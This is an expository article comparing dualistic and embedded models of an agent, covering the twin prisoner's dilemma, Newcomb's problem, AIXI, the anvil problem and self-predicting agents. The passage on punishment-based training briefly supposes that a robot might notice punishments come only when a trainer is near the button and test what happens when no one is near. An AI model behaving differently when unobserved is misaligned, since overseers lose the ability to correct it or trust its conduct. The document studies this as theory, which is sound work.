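# Dualistic and Naturalistic Models of an Agent's Environment, and Correlations with One's Own Decisions

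## An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. To choose well, it needs a model of its environment, which is a set of beliefs it can use to work out what each action would lead to. In a *dualistic* model, the agent is outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and perceptions. In a *naturalistic* model, the agent is part of the world, and its decisions are events that need explaining as much as any others. The difference hardly matters for many purposes, but it begins to matter when something else in the world tends to do what the agent does, although neither influences the other.

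The plainest case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two players sit in separate rooms. Each chooses once, to cooperate or to defect, and neither can see the other or send a signal. Both run the same deterministic program, from the same starting state and on the same inputs. The payoffs, with the player's own number first, are these:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
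| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Playing against a copy also raises the question of what the player should expect the copy to do.

Suppose the player's model includes the other room but not the player. The model then assigns some probability *q* to the copy cooperating, and *q* is the same whichever action the player is considering, unless the model wrongly includes a wire between the rooms. Cooperating brings 2*q* on average. Defecting brings 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, which is exactly 1 more whatever *q* is.

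Once the model includes the player's own choice, as the output of a program that is also running next door, two of the four cells become impossible. The player may not know what the program will output, but it can be sure that both rooms will produce the same thing. Supposing it cooperates, it should expect the other room to cooperate too, for a payoff of 2; supposing it defects, it should expect the other room to defect, for a payoff of 1.

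A player can expect the other to decide as it does without treating that as a reason to cooperate. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, wrote that he would defect however certain it was that both players would decide alike, since his choice would not affect how the other player treated him. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, hold that a player who recognizes the similarity can rationally cooperate. This is the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory over how to act on the expectation. It doesn't arise for a player whose model leaves out its own choice, because that player has no such expectation.

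### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast the two kinds of model using two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

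Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change, so she has no separate function to feed inputs into, and which action she takes is a fact about that environment. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties that set such an agent apart. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. They add that these properties are connected. For example, an environment much larger than Emmy has room for a second agent just like her, which can make her output hard to locate. Alexei's decisions enter his game only through the controller. But if two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, run the same code and have had the same experiences, both act on what the code decides, and it is no longer obvious where "her" output is. Demski and Garrabrant remark that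 she might consider herself to control both robots or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

The dualistic model is also called *Cartesian* or *decoupled*, and the naturalistic model is also called *physicalistic* or *embedded*. Some writers use these terms in a stronger sense than others. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions along with everything they perceive, but they still send actions to the world and receive percepts from it in regular alternation, which Emmy cannot count on. The weaker sense is enough for the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the player needs a model that predicts the player's own choice along with other things, and it can have such a model without knowing what the player itself is made of.

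The "Cartesian" dualism discussed here is a feature of an agent's model and implies nothing about what minds are, whereas Descartes held that the mind is a different substance from the body and could exist without it. A materialist can write a chess program that models the board and the opponent's replies but not the computer it runs on. That program is a dualistic agent, and this doesn't make it worse at chess. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call the dualistic assumption accurate for chess, go and video games.

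A commenter on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), an essay on the failings of Cartesian machines, pointed out that people who believe in immaterial souls still take into account that drugs and head injuries can change how they think. Such people already treat their own decisions as events with causes. The commenter took this as a sign that the distinction between dualistic and naturalistic models is not very deep, since a clever enough learner would come to include itself in its model. That may be true of people, but whether it is true of a machine depends on whether the hypotheses it starts with can include the machine itself.

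### Actions, percepts and beliefs

In both kinds of model, the agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent takes an *action* and receives a *percept*, which is everything that reaches it at that step, including any reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule that specifies how the agent acts after each possible history. Everitt and colleagues use policies that select a single action, whereas Meulemans and colleagues allow policies that assign probabilities to actions.

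An agent seldom knows which environment it is in. It starts with a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis about the environment a probability, or weight, before any evidence comes in. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken. Once the percept arrives, Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the percept. It then divides each result by the weighted average of those probabilities over all hypotheses, so that the weights still add up to 1.

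Suppose a player in a repeated game thinks its opponent is equally likely to always cooperate or to choose by tossing a fair coin. The opponent cooperates. This had probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, for an average of 3/4, so the player's weights on the two hypotheses become 2/3 and 1/3. A second cooperation changes them to 4/5 and 1/5.

In that example, only the percepts changed the weights of the hypotheses. The rule takes the player's action as given, which makes the model dualistic. For a choice to count as evidence, the hypotheses must assign probabilities to actions too. An action can then raise the weight of one hypothesis and lower that of another, just as a percept does.

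### Correlation without causation

One event can be evidence for another without affecting it. A falling barometer, for example, is evidence of a storm but does not cause it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a general principle for such cases. If two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event is a cause of both. Given this *common cause*, the two events are independent.

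The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. On one night in ten, the restaurant serves them tainted food. Each actor has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10 per cent chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 3 per cent of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3 per cent. Someone who hears that the leading lady is ill should therefore raise the probability that the leading man is ill from 17 per cent to about 43 per cent. Someone who already knows that the food was tainted puts that probability at 80 per cent, whether or not the leading lady is ill.

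In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the common cause is the program, together with its starting state and inputs. An observer who had already worked out the program's output would learn nothing more about the copy by watching the player. The player has not worked out this output while it is still deliberating, so it can learn about the copy from its own choice.

An action can be both a means to an end and evidence about the agent's environment. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, looking at cat pictures online may be a way to procrastinate and also evidence that the air in the room is bad. A dualistic model treats the action only as a means, while a naturalistic model treats it as both. This makes the naturalistic model harder to use, because the agent has to work out how much to change its beliefs about the air while it is still deciding whether to look at the pictures.

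### Newcomb's problem and what came after

The philosophical literature on actions as evidence developed around Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. Taking only the opaque box therefore yields $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both yields $1,001,000 or $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the general form of the problem as an inferior act that goes together with a good state of affairs it does nothing to bring about.

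Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on another prisoner's choice instead of a prediction. Lewis argued that this difference is not essential. The prediction need not come in advance, so long as the agent cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that some process takes place whose outcome could support one. The best such process is a replica of the agent facing a replica of the problem, and the most readily available replica is another person in the same situation.

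The puzzle does not require even a good replica, so dismissing exact copies as science fiction does not remove it. Lewis calculated that, with a million set against a thousand, the puzzle arises even if the partner's choice predicts one's own only slightly better than chance. If the partners are less alike than that, both schools of thought recommend defection.

A naturalistic way of representing choice had existed for some years by then. In *Decision*, Richard Jeffrey describes a framework that he and Ethan Bolker put forward in 1965. It places the decision-maker's choices and the states of the rest of nature in a single space of possibilities, where each point specifies both what the agent does and the state of everything else. Jeffrey calls this "a naturalistic view of the decision-maker". Probabilities over such a space can link the agent's choices to anything, including copies of the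 agent, but the framework does not explain where these links come from.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gave an account that applies at least to rational players, and he tested it on people. In a column first published in June 1983, he describes a letter asking twenty friends to each choose a single move to play against all nineteen others for real money. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid both players $3 and mutual defection paid both $1, while a lone defector got $5 and a lone cooperator got nothing. Hofstadter argued that if reason determines an answer, it determines the same answer for everyone, much as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Each friend should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, and cooperate, since each gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect. He called players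 *superrational* if they reason in this way and rely on one another to do so. Fourteen of the twenty friends defected. Demski notes that Hofstadter never developed the idea into a full theory.

One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came very close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted that six or seven players would cooperate (six did). He then worked out his best reply, which was to defect, as it is against any number of cooperators. Buresh had used himself as a model of the others, but he treated his own final choice as independent of theirs.

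Hofstadter thought this was where he went wrong. It is hard to be so sure, because the friends plainly did not all reason alike, and one person's choice is weak evidence about a group that splits fourteen to six. An exact copy of an agent is built to reason as the agent does, so the only remaining dispute is about what to do with the evidence.

Researchers in artificial intelligence approached the subject through a different problem. In *Naturalized Induction*, an entry begun in January 2014, Bensinger posed the open problem of designing a reasoning method that lets the reasoner treat itself as fully part of the world it reasons about. Damage was a greater concern there than cooperation between copies. A machine that has no hypothesis in which its own hardware fails cannot predict what will happen if it takes that hardware apart.

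In 2015, Everitt and colleagues combined the two lines of research by extending the philosophers' decision theories, which had dealt mostly with single choices, to an agent that acts and perceives over many steps inside its environment. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still counted environments with copies of the agent among the major open problems of decision theory.

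## The dualistic model and what it leaves out

For an agent with a single choice to make, the dualistic model comes down to one line. Each available action *a* comes with a probability distribution *P*ₐ over outcomes, so that *P*ₐ(*e*) is the probability of outcome *e* if the agent does *a*. The agent also has a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. It should choose the action for which this sum is largest:

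> Σₑ Pₐ(e) u(e)

Everitt and colleagues call this rule Savage decision theory, after the statistician Leonard Savage. Suppose a traveller cares only about arriving on time, so being on time has utility 1 and being late has utility 0. If the bus is on time on 70 per cent of days and the train on 90 per cent, the expected utility is 0.7 for the bus and 0.9 for the train, so she should take the train.

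Savage's rule takes the distributions as given. This works for the traveller because her figures describe buses and trains, and would be the same if she chose by tossing a coin.

### AIXI

An agent that acts many times in an unknown environment has to learn what its actions lead to. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that does this as well as unlimited computing power allows. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is a good test of the dualistic model because its mistakes can't be due to a lack of computing power.

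AIXI's hypotheses are all programs that read the agent's actions one at a time and print a percept after each action. A percept consists of an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Each program *q* runs on a universal Turing machine *U*, an idealized computer that can run any program.

Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024, and each extra bit halves it. These weights make up the *Solomonoff prior*, which Ray Solomonoff devised for predicting sequences. It favours simple environments without ruling out any that a computer could simulate. It also covers environments that involve chance, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

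Whenever a percept arrives, AIXI discards the programs that would have printed something else in response to the same actions, and it leaves the weights of the remaining programs unchanged. This is ordinary Bayesian updating for hypotheses that give each percept a probability of 1 or 0.

AIXI then plans to the end of its life. It considers each action it could take now, each percept that could follow, the best action to take after that percept, and so on. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent as a single formula, which is easier to read in two parts:

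> aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W
>
> W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here *k* is the current step and *m* is the agent's last step. The braces show what each maximum or sum runs over, and "arg max" picks out the action that achieves the maximum. The square brackets contain the total reward from step *k* on. *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) is the full output of program *q* given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, so *W* is the combined weight of all the programs that fit both the real past and the imagined future. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action. The surviving weights need not add up to 1, but rescaling them would not change which action is best.

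Suppose, for example, that only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. The agent has two buttons and looks one step ahead. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for the left button only, and the longer program gives a reward of 3 for the right button only. The left button is worth 4/5 on average and the right button 3/5, so AIXI presses the left one. The weights stay at 4 to 1 until the percept arrives, because both programs accept either button as input. If the percept contains no reward, AIXI discards the shorter program.

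### What the model assumes

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier introduction to the theory, describes AIXI as assuming nothing about its environment except that it follows a computable distribution. That is true of the list of programs. But the way AIXI connects to those programs involves four further assumptions:

- **The boundary is fixed.** Actions go out and percepts come in, through channels that the designer has laid down in advance, and nothing else crosses.
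- **Nothing in the environment can alter the policy.** Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist in this sense. Its actions depend on what it perceives, but no event can overwrite the rule that selects them.
- **The agent is larger than its environment.** AIXI weighs up every computable environment and is not itself computable, so no program on its list contains an AIXI, which also leaves it unable to predict other agents like itself exactly. A computable version called AIXI*tl* considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps per turn. It needs roughly *t* × 2ˡ steps per turn itself, so it does not fit on its own list either.
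- **The environment has no information about the agent except its past actions.** It cannot inspect the agent's code or run a copy of it.

A chess program comes close to meeting all of these conditions. The position changes only when someone moves, the opponent's moves cannot rewrite the program, and the board takes up very little memory. An ordinary opponent knows the program only by its play. Approximations of AIXI have done well in this sort of setting. Hutter reports that one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Pac-Man's frequent deaths do not stop the program from running. It receives each death as another percept and learns from it.

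The conditions fail if the chess game changes a little. An opponent with the program's source code can run it to find out the next move. If the room gets hot enough to slow the processor, the environment affects how the program chooses as well as what it sees. Everitt and colleagues mention machines that have to check, repair or upgrade themselves, such as distant space probes and robots in lethal surroundings. These machines need a model of their own workings because those workings are among the things they act on.

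### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot runs AIXI on a computer inside its body, in a world where such a computer is possible, and an anvil is within reach. Can the robot learn, without trying it, that dropping the anvil on the computer would stop it from making any more decisions?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, argued that it cannot. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the case, partly on Yudkowsky's behalf, as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI.

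When AIXI evaluates dropping the anvil, it works out which percepts might follow and what it would be best to do next. The formula takes a maximum at every later step, so it assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the best action, with its memories intact. AIXI can predict that the camera will go dark or that the arm will stop moving, but the formula can't represent the possibility that the computer will be crushed and stop choosing, or that it will be damaged and might choose badly.

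AIXI would still leave the anvil alone if it expected no reward afterwards. Bensinger doubts that it would expect this, because the Solomonoff prior gives more weight to shorter programs. In AIXI's experience, percepts have always continued and punishments have always ended. He argues that for any program that reproduces this past and then goes blank forever, at least one shorter program reproduces the same past and continues. If the switch to blankness takes 20 extra bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

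Xia replies that Solomonoff's method is very good at extrapolating trends. Given 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, it should give serious weight to a program that continues with 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger answers that a robot's experiences on the way to a fatal accident look nothing like a countdown. This seems right for an anvil but is less convincing for a battery that slowly runs down.

Xia also suggests training the robot with punishments that grow as it nears a cliff or an anvil. Bensinger raises three difficulties. The robot would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is actually dangerous. It might suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, and small punishments at the top would not rule this out. It would also notice that the punishments come only when someone is near the punishment button, and it might test what happens when nobody is near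 it.

Partial damage makes a better lesson because it does not depend on anyone's disapproval. Xia proposes holding a magnet to one of the robot's fuses and letting it see its right arm slow down. AIXI can treat this as an ordinary fact about the environment, that the command to raise the arm has a weaker effect when a magnet is in that place. After enough such experiments, the shortest program that fits its history may well contain the physics of the robot's wiring. The same physics implies that once an anvil has crushed the control unit, no command will have any effect and no reward will arrive. A program in which everything carries on as before would need a special exception for anvils, which would require extra bits. The argument from simplicity can therefore favour the prediction that keeps the robot safe.

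This works only for damage that shows up in AIXI's percepts as a change in what its commands do. Suppose engineers disturb the computer itself, so that the robot briefly does something the formula would never have selected. AIXI's record then contains an odd action, but the formula takes every past action as given and makes no inference about what produced it. A designer could have the agent recompute what it should have done at each step and compare this with what the cameras show. Any mismatch would be evidence that something can come between its choice and its movements. Even so, AIXI would treat the interference as happening outside itself, after the choice. As Bensinger points out, the agent also learns nothing from tampering that makes it forget the tampering took place.

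How much this counts against AIXI depends on what one expects of a learner. One reader commented under the dialogue that their own children would long ago have been maimed or killed by this kind of mistake without parental supervision. Hutter accepts that a robot run by AIXI would need a teacher at first, because it would otherwise run out of battery. He also expects its attitude to death to depend on its upbringing. He thinks it would probably kill itself if it had come to believe that death would bring the highest reward forever, and probably not if it expected the lowest. He leaves open whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in. Bensinger said in the discussion that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually developed one.

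### Missing probability as death

There is a way to find death in AIXI's mathematics without adding anything. Some programs on its list stop printing, for instance because they fall into an endless loop. No procedure can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to keep them. As a result, the probabilities that a hypothesis ν gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is

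> L = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | history, action)

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret *L* as the probability that the agent dies at that step, after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward treats death exactly like entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Expected reward is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its probability, so a reward that never comes and a reward of 0 both add nothing to it.

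So AIXI can act sensibly about death without having a concept of it. If it predicts a blank screen and zero reward forever after the anvil falls, it will make the same choices as an agent that expects to die. But those choices also depend on where zero falls on the scale of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which, at each step, an agent can take a reward of 1 safely or try for a reward of 2 with an even chance that the interaction ends instead. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2 to the power −*t*. Always playing safe then has an expected value of 1, and always taking the risk has an expected value of 2/3.

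If we subtract 3 from every reward, playing safe gives −2 at every step, for a total of −2, and taking the risk gives −1 for each step the agent survives, for a total of −1/3. The risky course is now better because death ends the negative rewards. When an agent is certain to keep receiving percepts, adding the same amount to every reward does not change its choices. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, and will seek death if its rewards are always negative.

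AIXI does not know its environment, and it learns about death from a biased sample because it has survived everything in its history. If one hypothesis gives AIXI a 50% chance of dying at every step, and another gives it no chance of dying but is otherwise identical, AIXI might start by giving them equal weight. After ten steps of survival, it would consider the safe hypothesis 1,024 times as likely as the other. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the course it actually follows approaches zero in the long run, however great the real risk. AIXI can still believe that other actions would kill it. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so its initial estimate of that risk does not change.

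The robot's list of hypotheses has therefore always included some in which its percepts end. Bensinger's objection about extra bits still applies to how much weight they get, and the missing probability appears wherever programs happen to stop, which has no special connection with anvils. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with real danger, and they consider it just as natural to read the shortfall as ignorance. On that reading, a hypothesis that stops printing has stopped making predictions, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. They show that one standard way of calculating expected utility under such ignorance gives the same values as AIXI's usual calculation when utility is the ordinary discounted sum of rewards. An agent with that utility would therefore behave identically under both readings.

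With suitable experience, AIXI may well come to avoid the anvil because it expects poor percepts afterwards, or none. But it cannot represent that the anvil would destroy the thing that selects its actions, because none of its hypotheses is about that thing.

### Actions that tell the agent nothing

The same gap matters when nothing threatens the agent. The actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ appear in the formula only as inputs to the program. No program assigns them a probability, so AIXI has no grounds for changing any program's weight when it acts. Meulemans and colleagues identify this as the fundamental difference between decoupled and embedded agents.

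The cat picture example from the previous section shows what the agent misses. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the air in the office is bad. People look at cat pictures 60 per cent of the time when the air is bad and 20 per cent of the time when it is good. A colleague who sees someone looking at cat pictures should raise the probability of bad air from 30 per cent to about 56 per cent. If the person is working instead, the colleague should lower it to about 18 per cent.

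An agent like AIXI in the same chair stays at 30 per cent whichever action it takes. Some of its programs describe bad air and others good air, but both sets take either action as input. A headache would change their weights, but the agent's own choice does not, even if it has read the statistics about everyone else in the building. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, it learns nothing about the other room from its own move. It does have programs in which the other player's move copies its own, as though a wire joined the two rooms, but whether repeated play could teach it to rely on them is a separate question.

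Savage's rule has the same difficulty. If bad air always causes a headache and nothing else does, the probability of a headache given that the agent looks at cat pictures could be 30 per cent, because looking at pictures doesn't affect the air, or 56 per cent, because people who look at them are more often in bad air. Everitt and colleagues point out that Savage's model doesn't specify *P*ₐ when a hidden state influences both the action and the outcome. The rule works with either number, so someone has to choose which one to use.

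## Models of a world that contains the agent

Savage's rule could not settle whether the chance of a headache in the office was 30 or 56 per cent, because it has no place for the state of the air. Everitt and colleagues provide one. Their simplest naturalistic model has an action *a*, a percept *e* and a hidden state *s*, which the agent cannot see and which may influence both its action and its percept. The probability of any combination of the three is a product:

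> P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

*P*(*s*) is the probability of the hidden state before the agent acts. In the office, the probability of bad air is 30 per cent. *P*(*e* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of a percept given the state and the action. A headache is certain in bad air and impossible in good air, whatever the agent does. A dualistic model can include both factors, and AIXI has counterparts of them in the weights and outputs of its programs.

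The new factor is *P*(*a* | *s*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* given that the world is in state *s*. The probability that the agent looks at cat pictures is 60 per cent in bad air and 20 per cent in good air. A dualistic model has no such factor because it takes the action as an input.

With all three factors, the agent can calculate both figures. Bad air together with looking at pictures has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and good air together with looking has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total probability of looking is therefore 0.32, and the probability of bad air given looking is 0.18 / 0.32, or about 56 per cent. The agent gets 30 per cent by leaving out *P*(*a* | *s*) and using *P*(*s*) alone. The two figures differ only because of that omission, and the model does not determine which one the agent should act on.

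### Actions with causes

Over many steps, the hidden state stays the same and can influence every action and percept, and each action and percept can influence all later ones. The agent's past actions are then also evidence about the hidden state. Suppose the air never changes and each morning's choice depends only on the air. An agent that has looked at cat pictures three mornings in a row, and has no other evidence, should put the probability of bad air at about 92 per cent.

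The model's probabilities for actions are beliefs about what the agent does, separate from the policy by which it chooses. The policy always picks a single action, but Everitt and colleagues require the model to give every available action a nonzero probability, because the agent could not work out the implications of taking an action with zero probability. The beliefs can also differ from the policy because the environment contains the agent and might alter its algorithm, in which case the agent may not do what it planned.

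Newcomb's problem fits this model, though a little awkwardly. Everitt and colleagues let *s* be the contents of the opaque box, which is full or empty with equal probability. If the box is full, the agent takes it alone with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 1 − ε that the box is full, given that the agent takes it alone. The model gets these probabilities right, but it does so by letting the contents of the box influence the choice, which they don't do in the story. There, the probabilities arise because some fact about the agent shapes both the forecast and the choice, and the model leaves that fact out.

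It also lets the modeller decide what counts as a hidden state. For any model of this kind, Everitt and colleagues can build another with only one possible hidden state that gives the same probabilities to every action and percept. In the office example, this second model would give a 56 per cent chance of a headache after looking at pictures and an 18 per cent chance after working, as if the pictures caused headaches. An agent that treats its actions as evidence behaves the same with either model, but one that considers only what its actions cause may behave differently. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for choosing between such models.

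They conclude that their agents are not fully physicalistic, because an agent's model of the environment does not contain the agent itself. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against one's own source code. The opponent defects if and only if the agent does, but their causal model does not capture this connection because it is logical, not causal. A modeller could add the correlation by hand, as with Newcomb's boxes, but could not derive it from the fact that both players run the same program. The model now includes the agent's action as an event with causes, but still leaves out the program that produces the action.

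### Universes

Meulemans and colleagues include the agent's whole way of acting in each hypothesis. They call such a hypothesis a *universe*, written λ, and it gives a probability to every possible history, actions included. Its agent part, λ(*a* | *h*), is the probability of the next action *a* given the history *h*. Its environment part, λ(*e* | *h*, *a*), is the probability of the percept *e* that follows. The agent part covers how the agent learns as well as what it does now. The environment part may contain other agents, which may be forming beliefs about this one.

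Formally, the universe takes the place of the hidden state *s*. But *s* could be any fact the modeller thought relevant, such as the quality of the air, while a universe is a complete account of how the agent and its surroundings behave. Everitt and colleagues also give their agent an accurate model to plan with, whereas Meulemans and colleagues' agent starts with many possible universes and has to learn which one it is in.

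It learns by updating twice in each round. A dualistic agent updates the weight *w* of each environment ν only once, when the percept arrives:

> w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

An agent with universes updates on its action first and then on the percept:

> Action: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)
>
> Percept: w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

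The denominators are weighted averages, ξ over environments and ρ over universes. The agent's *self-model* is ρ(*a* | *h*), its prediction of its own next action. Its prediction of the next percept is ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), which uses the weights already updated on the action. Both updates follow from applying Bayes' rule to the whole history, since a universe's probability for a history is the product of its probabilities for each action and percept in turn.

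Meulemans and colleagues give an example with two universes, which could describe a game between two players. Each player cooperates with probability 90 per cent in the friendly universe and defects with probability 90 per cent in the hostile one. One player's move does not affect the other's in either universe. The agent starts by giving both universes equal weight.

Suppose it cooperates. This had probability 0.9 in the friendly universe and 0.1 in the hostile one, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The agent now expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it had defected, the figure would be 0.18. A dualistic agent that kept only the environment part of each universe would expect cooperation with probability 0.5 in both cases. The weight of the friendly universe, or of its environment part, changes like this:

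| | Agent with universes | Dualistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 50% | 50% |
| After the agent cooperates | 90% | 50% |
| If the other player then cooperates | 98.8% | 90% |
| If the other player then defects | 50% | 10% |

A designer could make a dualistic agent behave like the agent with universes by giving it only one hypothesis, an environment in which the other player cooperates with probability 0.82 if the agent does and 0.18 if it does not. But the designer would first have to do the calculation with universes to find those probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues consider the difference mainly philosophical for agents that simply maximize expected reward, because both would make the same choices. The difference becomes practical for agents that explore to reduce their uncertainty. The dualistic agent is certain of its environment and has nothing to explore, whereas the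 agent with universes would still explore to find out which universe it is in.

Including the agent also changes what the agent has to learn. The true environment is the same whatever prior the agent starts with, but the true universe includes the agent's choices, which depend on its prior and its method of planning. If a programmer edits the prior, the universe that the agent has to predict may change too. It is also hard to determine whether any prior can give weight to the universe that it helps to produce.

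### Predicting oneself without learning about the world

An agent can have a self-model and still learn nothing about its environment from its own actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines such an agent, Self-AIXI, to avoid AIXI's exhaustive planning, which has to start again after every percept. Self-AIXI estimates the expected reward of each action it could take now, assuming it will then act as its self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

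The agent estimates that this choice is at least as good as following the self-model straight away. Its record of actions therefore contains small improvements, which the self-model can also learn to predict. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this with human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

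Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if its hypotheses about itself include its real policy and if some further conditions hold. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some of their assumptions unjustified and avoids them by having the agent occasionally act at random. In tests of simplified versions, Self-AIXI outperformed AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

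Self-AIXI does not know in advance what it will do, and it learns about itself by watching what it does. But it has one set of weights for policies, which it updates only on actions, and another for environments, which it updates only on percepts. Wyeth and Hutter write the assumption behind this as a formula for the starting weight of a policy π together with an environment ν:

> w(π, ν) = 2^(−K(π)) × 2^(−K(ν))

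*K* measures an object's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The joint weight is the product of one weight for the policy and one for the environment, so the two are independent, and learning about one tells you nothing about the other.

In the game above, Self-AIXI therefore has to consider four combinations, because it and its opponent might each be the cooperative kind of player or the other kind. With equal weights, each combination starts at 25 per cent. If the agent cooperates, the two combinations in which it is the cooperative kind rise to 45 per cent each, and the other two fall to 5 per cent each. The agent is now 90 per cent sure that it is the cooperative kind, but it still assigns a 50 per cent probability to its opponent being that kind.

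An agent that models universes would get exactly the same result if it started with these four weights. Updating on actions changes beliefs about the environment only if the prior already links policies with environments, as the prior with two universes did. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs *coupled* and regard Self-AIXI as a decoupled agent that has a self-model.

For an agent's choice to be evidence about the world, its hypotheses have to predict its actions and link them to other things, and the agent has to update on what it does. Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* proposes an agent whose hypotheses generate complete histories, including actions, and which acts by sampling from the actions it predicts. But the paper treats actions as interventions rather than evidence, so only percepts change the hypotheses' weights. If this agent considered the friendly and hostile universes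 equally likely before cooperating, it would still do so afterward.

### An agent made of bits

An agent that models universes containing itself has an advantage over AIXI in dealing with damage, because it can learn from its own odd actions. If it acts strangely after engineers disturb its computer, that is evidence that it is in a universe where such disturbances affect its actions.

The advantage may disappear when the agent plans. Meulemans and colleagues define a *best response* by replacing the self-model's predictions with whatever policy would earn the most reward. An agent that plans this way assumes that it will keep choosing well after the anvil falls, which was AIXI's mistake. They also define an agent that chooses the best action for the current step and, like Self-AIXI, uses its self-model to predict its later actions, so it can expect those actions to go wrong.

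Part of the dualistic boundary remains in both cases, because the agent still knows in advance which parts of its history are actions and which are percepts. Any universe can be divided into a policy and an environment, so a single universe taken alone looks just like a dualistic agent interacting with its environment. The models are naturalistic in that the agent is uncertain which universe it is in and its prior links the policy to the environment. Meulemans and colleagues do not consider cases in which the environment modifies the agent's policy.

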